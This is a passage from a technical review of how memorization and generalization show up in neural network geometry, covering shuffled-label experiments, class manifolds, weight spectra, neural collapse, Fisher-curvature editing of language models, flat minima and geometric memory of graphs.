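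Shuffling should leave some images with their correct label by chance. If every label were wrong, the label "dog" would mean that an image does not show a dog, and the network could learn from that instead of memorizing. Shuffled labels also take longer to fit than true ones, so after equal training the two networks may differ only because the one trained on true labels has fit them more closely. Comparing the networks at the same training loss reduces this problem.

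### Class manifolds

A class manifold is the cloud of hidden vectors that the images of one class produce at a given layer. The last layer of a classifier separates classes with flat boundaries, which is easier when the clouds are compact. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured how easily the classes can be separated this way at each layer.

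Suppose a layer has N dimensions and each of P classes is randomly labeled plus or minus. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the plus classes from the minus classes for most such labelings. If each class consists of 50 images with nothing in common, the capacity is 2/50, or 0.04, so separating 100 classes takes about 2,500 dimensions, while better organized classes need fewer.

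The boundary depends only on points at the edges of the clouds. A weighted combination of these points in one cloud is called its anchor point, and it moves when the other clouds are rearranged. The radius and dimension of a manifold are averages over many arrangements:

radius² = average of |s|²

dimension = average of (t · ŝ)²

Here s is the anchor point measured from the center of the cloud, ŝ is s rescaled to length 1, and t is a random vector that represents the influence of the other clouds. For a ball in D dimensions, s lies along the same line as t, so the formula gives the average squared length of t, which is D. Unlike the participation ratio, this dimension counts only the variation that affects the boundary. A smaller radius or a lower dimension increases the capacity.

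### Memorization in the later layers

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels shuffled. They then grouped the hidden vectors of the mislabeled images by true label and, separately, by assigned label. The groups by true label should be compact if the network has learned general features, while the groups by assigned label should be compact if it has memorized the wrong labels.

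When test accuracy was highest, the true groups of mislabeled images looked like those of test images at every layer, and the assigned groups had a capacity near the minimum of 0.04. The network gave many mislabeled images their correct label, although it was being trained on the wrong one. By the end of training, it had fitted the wrong labels. In the last few layers, the assigned groups had become compact and the true groups tangled, while the early layers had hardly changed.

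To test whether the later layers were responsible, the researchers reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier point in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters across an image) restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its earlier peak, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting early layers did not produce this recovery. The result is consistent with Feldman and Zhang, who did not find memorized examples when they retrained only the last layer.

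Stephenson and colleagues also explain why memorization comes late in training. At first, correctly labeled images of trucks push the weights in similar directions because trucks share features. Images randomly labeled "truck" push the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects mostly cancel. Their average effect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of such images, so the network initially learns from the correct labels.

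### Class geometry across double descent

Stephenson and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18, another standard classifier, with 10% of the labels shuffled. At the end of training, the manifold dimension of the test images fell, rose and fell again as the network got wider, much as test error did. The radius and the correlation between class centers did not follow this pattern. A higher dimension makes classes harder to separate, which could explain the extra errors, but the researchers do not explain why the dimension rises. Measuring the dimension requires labeled test images, which are enough to calculate test error directly.

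Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, found a similar peak in richness, which measures how strongly the activations of images predicted to be in the same class can line up with random patterns of plus and minus signs. Richness peaked near the interpolation threshold, usually slightly after it, and fell in wider networks. With no added label noise, however, ResNet-18 had a double descent in test error but not in richness. Richness also generally decreased as the share of wrong labels rose, even though the networks then had more to memorize, so it is a poor measure of how much a network has memorized.

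A more direct approach is to look at where mislabeled images lie among the network's hidden vectors. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) used the vectors just before the output layer to find each mislabeled image's nearest neighbors among the correctly labeled images. They then calculated how often most of these neighbors belonged to the mislabeled image's true class. They hypothesized that wide networks isolate a wrong label by surrounding the image with correctly labeled images of its true class, so that the error affects few new images.

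| Network and data | Share near the interpolation threshold | Share in wide networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | about 70% | nearly 100% |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | dips below 60% | about 60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | falls to 0% | 0% |

The ResNet-18 result contradicts the hypothesis, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Mislabeled images sat among images of their assigned class, yet the network's test error still fell a second time, so isolation is not necessary for the second descent. Training may also contribute little to the MNIST result. Nearest-neighbor classification works well on digits even from raw pixels, so an untrained network of the same width would be a useful control.

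### Weight spectra

Signatures based on weights can be computed without images. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) compared fully connected networks trained on MNIST with true labels to networks trained with shuffled labels. Both kinds of network fitted more than 99% of their training labels. The measurements below describe the first layer, which maps 784 pixels to 512 activations.

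| Measure | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Outlying eigenvalues | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank, as a share of the maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

All three geometric measures use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, as correlation traps and the exponent α do. For a matrix of random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the range of these eigenvalues. After division by the number of inputs, the upper limit is

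σ²(1 + √γ)²

where σ² is the variance of the starting weights and γ is the ratio of the matrix's dimensions, here 512/784. The limit is then about 3.3σ², and any eigenvalue above it counts as an outlier. There were 33 outliers with true labels and 389 with shuffled ones.

Loftus argues that ten classes require changes along only a few directions, whose number is roughly proportional to the number of classes. Random labels share no pattern, so each example adds a separate change until the layer runs out of directions. However, the number of outliers also depends on the size of the weights. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, doubling every weight in an untrained layer would turn about half of its eigenvalues into outliers, though the layer would have learned nothing. Some of the 76% may reflect growth in the weights.

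The tail index avoids this problem because rescaling the weights does not change it. It is a version of α fitted to the largest tenth of the eigenvalues, and a low index means that a few are much larger than the rest. About 23% of the eigenvalues in this group are more than twice the group's lower limit when the index is 2.1, compared with about 9% when it is 3.5. The differences between the two networks persisted when Loftus compared them at the same training loss, so differences in training progress don't explain them.

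The memorizing network had the lower effective rank, the opposite of what one might expect. A likely reason is that effective rank also counts the random variation left over from the starting weights. Suppose a layer starts with 100 eigenvalues of 1. If learning a rule raises one of them to 10, the effective rank falls to 88. If memorization raises 40 of them to 10, it falls to 62. The drop is larger because memorization leaves the eigenvalues less equal, even though it changes far more directions.

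The direction of the difference depends on the layer. In the first fully connected layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank fell from 0.985 to 0.691 with true labels, but only from 0.984 to 0.933 with shuffled labels. The share of outliers also varies. In the deepest convolutional layer, it was 49% with true labels and 84% with shuffled labels, so a cutoff chosen for the MNIST network would misclassify a network that generalizes.

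Effective dimension, the corresponding measure for hidden vectors, doesn't consistently rise or fall with accuracy either. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a higher effective dimension at the output correlated with better accuracy in 52 ImageNet classifiers, but with worse accuracy in eight language models fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences (correlation −0.96).

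The tail index worked best when only the share of wrong labels varied. Loftus trained MNIST networks with 21 noise levels from 0 to 100% and predicted the test accuracy at each level from the other levels. The tail index of the second layer explained 98.4% of the variance in test accuracy, compared with 75.0% for effective rank and 4.4% for the overall weight norm. Loftus then kept the labels correct and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay in 180 combinations. The tail index explained only 16.7% of the variance in these networks, less than the weight norm at 21.9%. Their accuracies covered a narrow range, from 91.1% to 98.6%, but Loftus found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where the range was wider. The tail index therefore seems to detect wrong labels rather than measure generalization itself.

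A low tail index is not always good, either, since α also fell when Prakash and Martin's digit network lost its ability to generalize.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a regular arrangement of hidden vectors that often appears when a classifier keeps training after fitting every label. In the last hidden layer, the vectors for each class converge on their mean. The class means become equally far apart and form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from their common center, is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

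In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) found the same orderly arrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, so the arrangement alone is not evidence that a network has understood its classes. Wider networks fitted more of the random labels and collapsed more fully.

Zhu and colleagues' theory explains why collapse doesn't require meaningful labels. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to place each training image anywhere in the last hidden layer. The only arrangement that minimizes the usual loss with weight decay is then a simplex with every image at its class mean, regardless of what the images show. They also trained networks on true labels with three different algorithms. All the networks collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably.

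A collapsed last layer also has the same effective dimension with either kind of label. Ten equally common classes at the corners of a simplex spread their variance equally over nine directions, so the effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is 9. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that collapse cannot show whether a network generalizes, and suggests instead measuring how well the classes are separated in intermediate layers.

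Collapse can also be measured on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divided the average squared distance of images from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. This ratio often approached zero on training images but never did on test images. As they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images, so stronger collapse on the training set went with worse generalization.

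Hui and colleagues caution that they trained for a finite time, and that with longer training the ratio on training images might reach zero for every dataset size. The lower ratio on test images is unsurprising, since a network that classifies new images well has to keep their classes apart. Generalization also doesn't require collapse, because a network that sees each training example at most once can generalize well without fitting its training set closely enough to collapse.

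### When only some labels are wrong

Real datasets usually contain some wrong labels. Loftus calibrated the tail index on networks trained with known shares of random labels, then tested whether it could estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, the estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and by 9 points when about 40% were. People make systematic mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs, that are absent from random labels. Even on artificial noise, the method's average error in predicting test accuracy was 1.5 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, so a network that had memorized only a handful of wrong labels would be hard to detect.

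Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, studied networks trained on data in which typically 30% to 60% of the labels were wrong. The networks learned the real classes and also memorized nearly all of the wrong labels. Their class means still came close to a regular simplex, so the simplex could not be used to detect the memorized labels. The mislabeled images stayed scattered outside the main class clusters, whereas in the ResNet-18 result of Gu and colleagues, mislabeled images joined the class they had been assigned. The position of an image is therefore not a reliable sign of memorization either.

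The researchers also used persistent homology to count loops that connect different classes in the hidden vectors of test images. They started with networks that had ignored the wrong labels, then trained them to memorize those labels. In three runs, the count rose from 90 to 221, from 91 to 254 and from 111 to 219. This is good evidence that memorizing changes the geometry, because the researchers controlled how much each network memorized. But once they knew the share of wrong labels a network had memorized, the count barely improved predictions of its accuracy.

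Their count of loops *within* classes was much less stable. In runs with the same random seed, it ranged from 16 to 26 depending only on how often the researchers paused training to test the network, because the pauses changed the order of later training images. Accuracy varied by only about one percentage point.

Further training can also remove most memorized labels. Zhang, Liu and Wang took a network that had memorized 99.9% of the wrong labels in a set of house-number photographs and continued training it on only the correctly labeled images. The share of wrong labels it still had memorized fell to 11%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 63.0% to 91.9%. A network that had never trained on the wrong labels reached about 96%. The general features had evidently survived, as they had in the early layers of Stephenson and colleagues' network.

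To estimate how much accuracy memorization costs, Zhang, Liu and Wang fitted the formula

loss of accuracy = C · m · η/(1 − η)

where η is the share of wrong labels, m is the fraction of them that the network memorizes, and C is about 0.38 for networks with around 11 million weights. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the network memorizes them all, it loses about 25 percentage points. At 1%, the formula gives a loss of only 0.4 points. That figure is an extrapolation, and the formula was already inaccurate for CIFAR-10 at 20%. Still, it suggests that a few memorized errors may hardly affect overall accuracy, so a signature that tracks accuracy could easily miss them.

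Mislabeled examples also differ from the rare but correctly labeled photographs among Feldman and Zhang's memorized examples. A network can memorize a photograph of an unusual truck labeled "truck" without placing it in the wrong class, so the truck's nearest neighbors and the loops between classes may not show that it was memorized.

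## Curvature of the loss

Curvature describes how much the loss or the outputs change when a network's weights move slightly, whereas effective rank and the tail index describe how the weights are arranged. Researchers have used curvature to look for memorized content and to remove it from trained models.

### The loss surface and Fisher information

Every setting of the weights has a loss. With two weights, one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, and training as a walk downhill to the bottom of a valley. At the bottom the slope is zero, and a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about

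½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 along one with curvature 0.01.

Fisher information measures how the network's outputs react, instead of the loss. For one input x, it is

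F_x = Σ_c p(c) s_c s_cᵀ

where p(c) is the probability the network gives to answer c, and s_c lists how fast log p(c) changes with each weight. The Fisher matrix of a dataset is the average of F_x over its inputs. The formula uses the network's own probabilities, so it needs no labels. With the usual loss for classifiers, the Fisher matrix equals the average Hessian one would get if the correct answers followed those probabilities.

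### Shared and private directions

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* explains that the case for using curvature as a signature rests on averaging over training examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Changing the weights along one shared direction affects all of them, with a curvature of 1 for each. Each example also has a private direction that affects only its own output, with a curvature of 50. In the average, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has a curvature of only 50/1,000, or 0.05. With N examples, averaging divides the curvature of a private direction by N. General structure should therefore lie in high-curvature directions and memorized content in low-curvature ones.

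This seems to contradict *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, which reports *high* curvature around mislabeled, conflicting and rare images, and finds that curvature agrees closely with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the two findings by explaining that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply, but in a different direction for each, so the average over many examples is flat. In the numerical example, the loss on a single example curves 50 times more sharply along its private direction than along the shared one, while the average loss curves 20 times less sharply along that private direction than along the shared one.

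Like the earlier work, recent work on image generators measures how the loss reacts to changes in the image, not in the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a model starts to memorize at about the step where the curvature around validation images begins to differ from the curvature around training images. The curvature around a single image did not indicate how often the model copied it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes sharp minima around individual memorized images, which are replaced by a smoother surface as the model generalizes.

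The averaging argument has two exceptions. If 100 of the 1,000 examples are copies of one image, the direction for that image has an average curvature of 5, which is higher than the shared direction's. And if only a few inputs need a general rule, averaging reduces its curvature as much as it reduces a memorized example's.

### Removing low-curvature directions from a language model

The Fisher matrix of a whole language model is far too large to compute. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, an approximation that treats each weight matrix W separately:

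1. Run the model on text (about 20 million tokens, or word pieces) and record the activations *a* that enter W and the gradients *g* at its output.
2. Average *aa*ᵀ and *gg*ᵀ to get two much smaller matrices, and find their eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
3. Pair every gradient eigenvector with every activation eigenvector. Each pair is a direction in the space of W, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
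4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest from W.

Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They then gave the edited model 64 tokens from each passage it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48. They also asked it to supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations.

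| Version of the model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the edits did some general damage. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off, and its effect carried over poorly to the quotations. The curvature edit needs no such list, although Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose the layers.

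The third row weakens the case for curvature, because removing small singular values worked almost as well without using any information about the data. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a model with 1 billion weights, which recited 27.7% of them after that edit and 39.6% after small singular values were removed. Neither edit fully erased the text. Shifting the position of the prompts raised the average longest exact match after the curvature edit from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

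The edit also affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy barely fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the names of company CEOs.

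Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or whether precise calculation needs narrow, specialized directions. The second would be an instance of the dilution problem, since most text contains no sums. A network trained only on addition would presumably have its rule in high-curvature directions, while a language model could have the same rule in low-curvature ones. Low curvature therefore shows that few inputs use a direction, but doesn't show that the direction stores a memorized example.

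A classifier trained on known wrong labels gives a cleaner test. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then used curvature to edit its first and last layers. The edit cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of those images it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing small singular values instead suppressed the wrong labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%, so using curvature improved generalization more in this experiment.

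Other papers use the same directions to add information. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits a language model only along low-curvature directions, to protect its general abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for both learning and unlearning. If the curvature is at most κ in every allowed direction, a change ΔW along these directions adds at most about ½κ|ΔW|² to the loss on the data one wants to preserve.

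### Random images and wrong labels

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* tests the averaging argument on smaller networks, where the researchers could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. After training, they kept only the part of one layer's weights along its top *k* Fisher eigenvectors.

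In the first layer of a standard ResNet-20, about 45 of the 432 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, both old and new. With only those directions, the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on, where guessing would give 10%. In the last layer, no choice of *k* separated photographs from noise images, because accuracy on both rose together as *k* increased. The network represents the two kinds of image in much the same way by that layer.

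The first-layer result may partly reflect the noise images' unusual appearance. A first layer detects simple patterns such as edges, and directions that respond to noise are of little use for photographs, whether or not the network has memorized anything. The researchers also measured which images contribute to each eigenvector. Photographs contributed most at the top of the spectrum, and noise images contributed most at the bottom. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, provided a harder test because mislabeled photographs look like any others. In that network, correctly labeled and mislabeled images contributed in a constant ratio across the spectrum.

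Projection still worked to some extent in the second network, but how well depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a late convolutional layer, a matrix computed from correctly labeled images separated true labels from memorized ones most cleanly, but computing it required knowing which labels were correct. With this matrix, the network recovered the true labels of many mislabeled images. The separation was weaker with a matrix computed from a sample of the full training set. Across the network as a whole, it broke down. One possible reason is that the Fisher matrix gives more weight to uncertain predictions. With two classes, an example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for a prediction made with 99% confidence and 0.09 for one made with 90%. If the network is less sure of memorized labels, a small share of wrong labels could have a large effect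 on the matrix.

The researchers also removed the sharpest directions of one image at a time. If each memorized image had its own direction, this should not have affected the others, and for mislabeled photographs it barely did. The noise images, however, evidently shared directions. Removing the top nine directions of a single noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than a percentage point.

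A third experiment used in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt gave a small transformer input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. When the training set contained few different rules, the model first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of that ability as it memorized the training rules. Keeping only the top Fisher directions of one component, the feed-forward part of the second block, restored about half of the lost ability. Doing the same to any other component made the model worse on both training and new rules.

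A linear model in the same paper shows when such an edit should help. It has *r* useful features and *d* "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify individual examples. Fitting *n* examples with noisy labels makes the model use the barcodes to explain the noise. Deleting them afterward lowers the expected error on new data by

σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples and 10 useful features, the gain is 0.1σ² for 89 barcode features and 8.9σ² for 889. In practice, weak useful features mix with the barcodes in the low-curvature directions, so deleting those directions also removes real information. With few wrong labels, it was best to keep everything.

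### Flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weight space, generalize better than sharp ones. Weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe, which suggests less overfitting.

This is compatible with finding general structure in high-curvature directions. In the example with 1,000 private directions, the curvatures add up to 1 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 51, and 50 of that comes from memorization. The memorizing network is sharper in total, although each private direction is nearly flat. The largest eigenvalue would be 1 with or without the private directions, so a comparison based on it would miss the memorization.

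The main objection, from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), is that rescaling two layers in opposite directions changes the curvature and the weight norm but not the outputs. In the earlier two-weight network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with a single example (x = 1, y = 1) and half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is w₂² along w₁ and w₁² along w₂. The total equals the squared weight norm, so changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 raises it from 2 to 100.01. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is nonzero. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead doesn't help, because that volume is infinite around every such minimum.

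Relative flatness avoids the problem by multiplying curvatures by products of the weights. For w₂ in the example, this gives w₂² × w₁², which is 1 in both versions. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tracked relative flatness in transformers that grokked modular arithmetic. It stayed high while the networks memorized and dropped sharply as they began to generalize.

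Han and colleagues trained an image classifier with a reward for sharpness. Its validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60%, compared with about 78% in normal training, and recovered once they removed the reward. They conclude that flatness is probably necessary for generalization. But the reward takes effect only when the network's predictions are uncertain, so it works against the ordinary loss and may have hurt accuracy in other ways. Encouraging flatness also brings little improvement.

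Correcting sharpness for scale does not guarantee a useful signature either. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that the corrected measures correlate poorly with generalization in modern settings. They correlate more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set.

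### Does Fisher projection escape the objection?

Rescaling whole layers does not affect how directions rank by curvature within a layer. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 lowers every Fisher eigenvalue in the first layer by a factor of 100. The eigenvectors and their order stay the same, so projecting that layer removes the same part of the function. Both K-FAC editing and the ResNet-20 experiments rank directions this way. If directions from all layers were ranked together, rescaling could change their order.

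Rescaling individual hidden units can change which directions an edit keeps. Suppose a layer has two units, each with one incoming weight, and the Fisher eigenvalues for those weights are 4 and 1. An edit that keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue keeps the first unit. If we multiply that unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's eigenvalue drops to 0.04, so the edit keeps the second unit instead.

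Some Fisher-based quantities do not depend on how one writes the weights, but they cannot rank directions in weight space. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) proposes a norm based on θᵀFθ, where θ is the list of all weights. In the two-weight example it is 4 for both versions, but it is a single number for the entire network. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, also stay the same if G, a rule for measuring distance in weight space, changes along with the weights. But if G is the Fisher matrix and the Hessian equals it, every eigenvalue is 1, so the eigenvalues cannot rank directions.

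Fisher projection therefore works only if training tends to settle on a particular scaling of the units, which weight decay encourages. In Merullo and colleagues' vision transformers, stronger weight decay generally sharpened the separation between memorized and other images. This fits the explanation, though weight decay also affects what a network memorizes.

### The local learning coefficient

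The local learning coefficient, the complexity measure in Chen and colleagues' analysis of polygons, does not depend on scaling. Near a minimum, the weights with loss within ε of the lowest value form a region whose volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is just w₁², the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A smooth change of coordinates alters the volume but not the exponent. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

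In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated this coefficient in small networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the coefficient rose to a peak after the networks had fitted their training set, then fell as validation accuracy increased. The estimate used only training data, yet it closely followed the validation loss. The total curvature of the loss rose and fell in the same way during grokking, but began to rise again afterward while the coefficient kept falling.

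Cullen and colleagues' theory fits this measured fall in the coefficient poorly. For a network with K hidden units, it gives a coefficient of at most pK/2 for memorizing and K(3p − 1)/2 for generalizing. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, that is at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing, whereas the measured coefficient was lower for generalizing. The memorizing formula assumes a frozen first layer, so it covers fewer weights. Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower value if the generalizing network effectively uses fewer units, but it would have to use no more than about a third of them to bring its coefficient down to the memorizing bound. The measured coefficient also grew with width, even though networks of every width generalized, so no fixed cutoff could separate the two solutions.

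The memorizing solution can even have the lower coefficient. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on prompts from a fixed set of linear rules, much like those in the in-context experiment above. Networks trained on up to 128 rules memorized them, while those trained on 362 or more learned a general method. With few rules, the memorizing networks had a lower coefficient than the general method, but their coefficient rose above it as the number of rules grew. Storing a few rules is simpler than learning a general method, just as storing a few sums takes a smaller weight norm than computing the rule for addition.

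With an intermediate number of rules, the networks first approached the general solution and then moved to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff in which the general solution has the advantage early because it is simpler, but the memorizing solution eventually replaces it because it fits the training rules more closely. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the more complex memorizing solution doesn't have this advantage.

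## Memorized facts with a global structure in language models

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks often arrange memorized facts in an orderly way. This conflicts with many proposed signatures, which assume that memorization leaves disorder, such as a separate direction for each example, while a rule leaves order, such as the circles for modular addition. Facts are a good test of this assumption because a language model can only memorize a fact that no rule predicts, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia.

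### Two ways to store a graph

The researchers represent facts as a graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges join entities that occur together in a training example. Given a node u, the network assigns a score f(u)[v] to every node v. It has memorized the graph when the neighbors of u get the highest scores. Below, Φ(u) is the embedding of u.

Associative memory uses a lookup matrix W:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W ≈ Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

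The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, so the score is high only when an edge joins u and v. In its simplest form, geometric memory has no lookup matrix:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The embeddings themselves now have to hold the facts, and the score reflects how close two nodes are in the whole graph.

Suppose six nodes form a ring, and the training examples contain only the six pairs of neighbors. An associative memory can give each node its own axis and put a 1 in W for each pair of neighbors. A geometric memory can place the nodes at 60-degree intervals on a circle of radius 1.

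| Pair | Steps apart | Associative score | Geometric score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The geometric scores reflect that D is opposite A, even though this fact is not in any training example. A also scores highest with itself, so the network needs an extra mechanism to suppress that answer.

The circle comes from the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbors and a 0 everywhere else. The square of this matrix counts the two-step routes between nodes, its cube counts the three-step routes, and so on. The leading eigenvectors increasingly dominate these higher powers, so embeddings built from those eigenvectors carry information about distant nodes.

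Embeddings alone do not always show which kind of memory a network has. If each node has its own axis but W contains the geometric scores from the table, the network produces the outputs of a geometric memory even though its embeddings look arbitrary.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a central node from which many separate paths of equal length lead outward. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on one fixed graph with two kinds of example:

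- Edge examples give a node and ask for an adjacent one. They covered every edge, in both directions.
- Path examples give the last node of a path and ask for the whole path, starting from the center. They covered 75% of the paths.

The test used the remaining paths. The network had seen each of their edges, but none of these paths as a whole. The hard part is choosing the first node after the center, because thousands of branches start there. After that, each step leads to the next node outward.

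To find the first node, a model with associative memory must look up the neighbor of the last node, then that node's neighbor, and so on back toward the center. Training gives no feedback on these intermediate steps, so the researchers argue that the task should get exponentially harder as the path gets longer. A model with geometric memory needs only one comparison if the nodes of each path lie close together, because the right branch is then the one whose first node is nearest to the last node.

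Transformers and Mamba, another sequence architecture, chose the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. Random guessing among 10,000 branches would be right 0.01% of the time. The networks succeeded even when the path examples trained them to predict only the first node. As the geometric account predicts, the embeddings of a path's first and last nodes were closer to each other than to those of other paths. A transformer whose embeddings were frozen at random values failed to learn the task in 50,000 epochs.

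Memorizing the graph was essential to this success. Transformers that were instead given a new graph in each prompt did no better than chance, even on tiny graphs. On a harder graph, in which the paths keep branching, accuracy was above chance, but the task was much more difficult when the test paths started on branches that none of the training paths used.

### Why the usual explanations fall short

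The geometry also appeared in networks trained only on edges, without path examples, and it was clearer in Mamba than in the transformer. With further training on first nodes, these networks briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before getting worse again.

Lack of capacity for a lookup table does not explain the geometry either. An earlier theoretical result implies that a layer with m dimensions and m² free weights can store roughly m² associations. With 384 dimensions, that is about 147,000 associations, more than the roughly 100,000 edges in a path-star graph with 50,000 nodes, counting each direction separately. Experiments on small graphs confirmed that networks with frozen embeddings could store every edge associatively. The geometry also formed without weight decay or dropout.

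On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network with frozen embeddings stored the edges in two training steps, while a geometry took about 100 steps to form, so the geometry was not easier to find. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a geometry to form. Still, the order resembles grokking, because the network fits its training data before organizing it.

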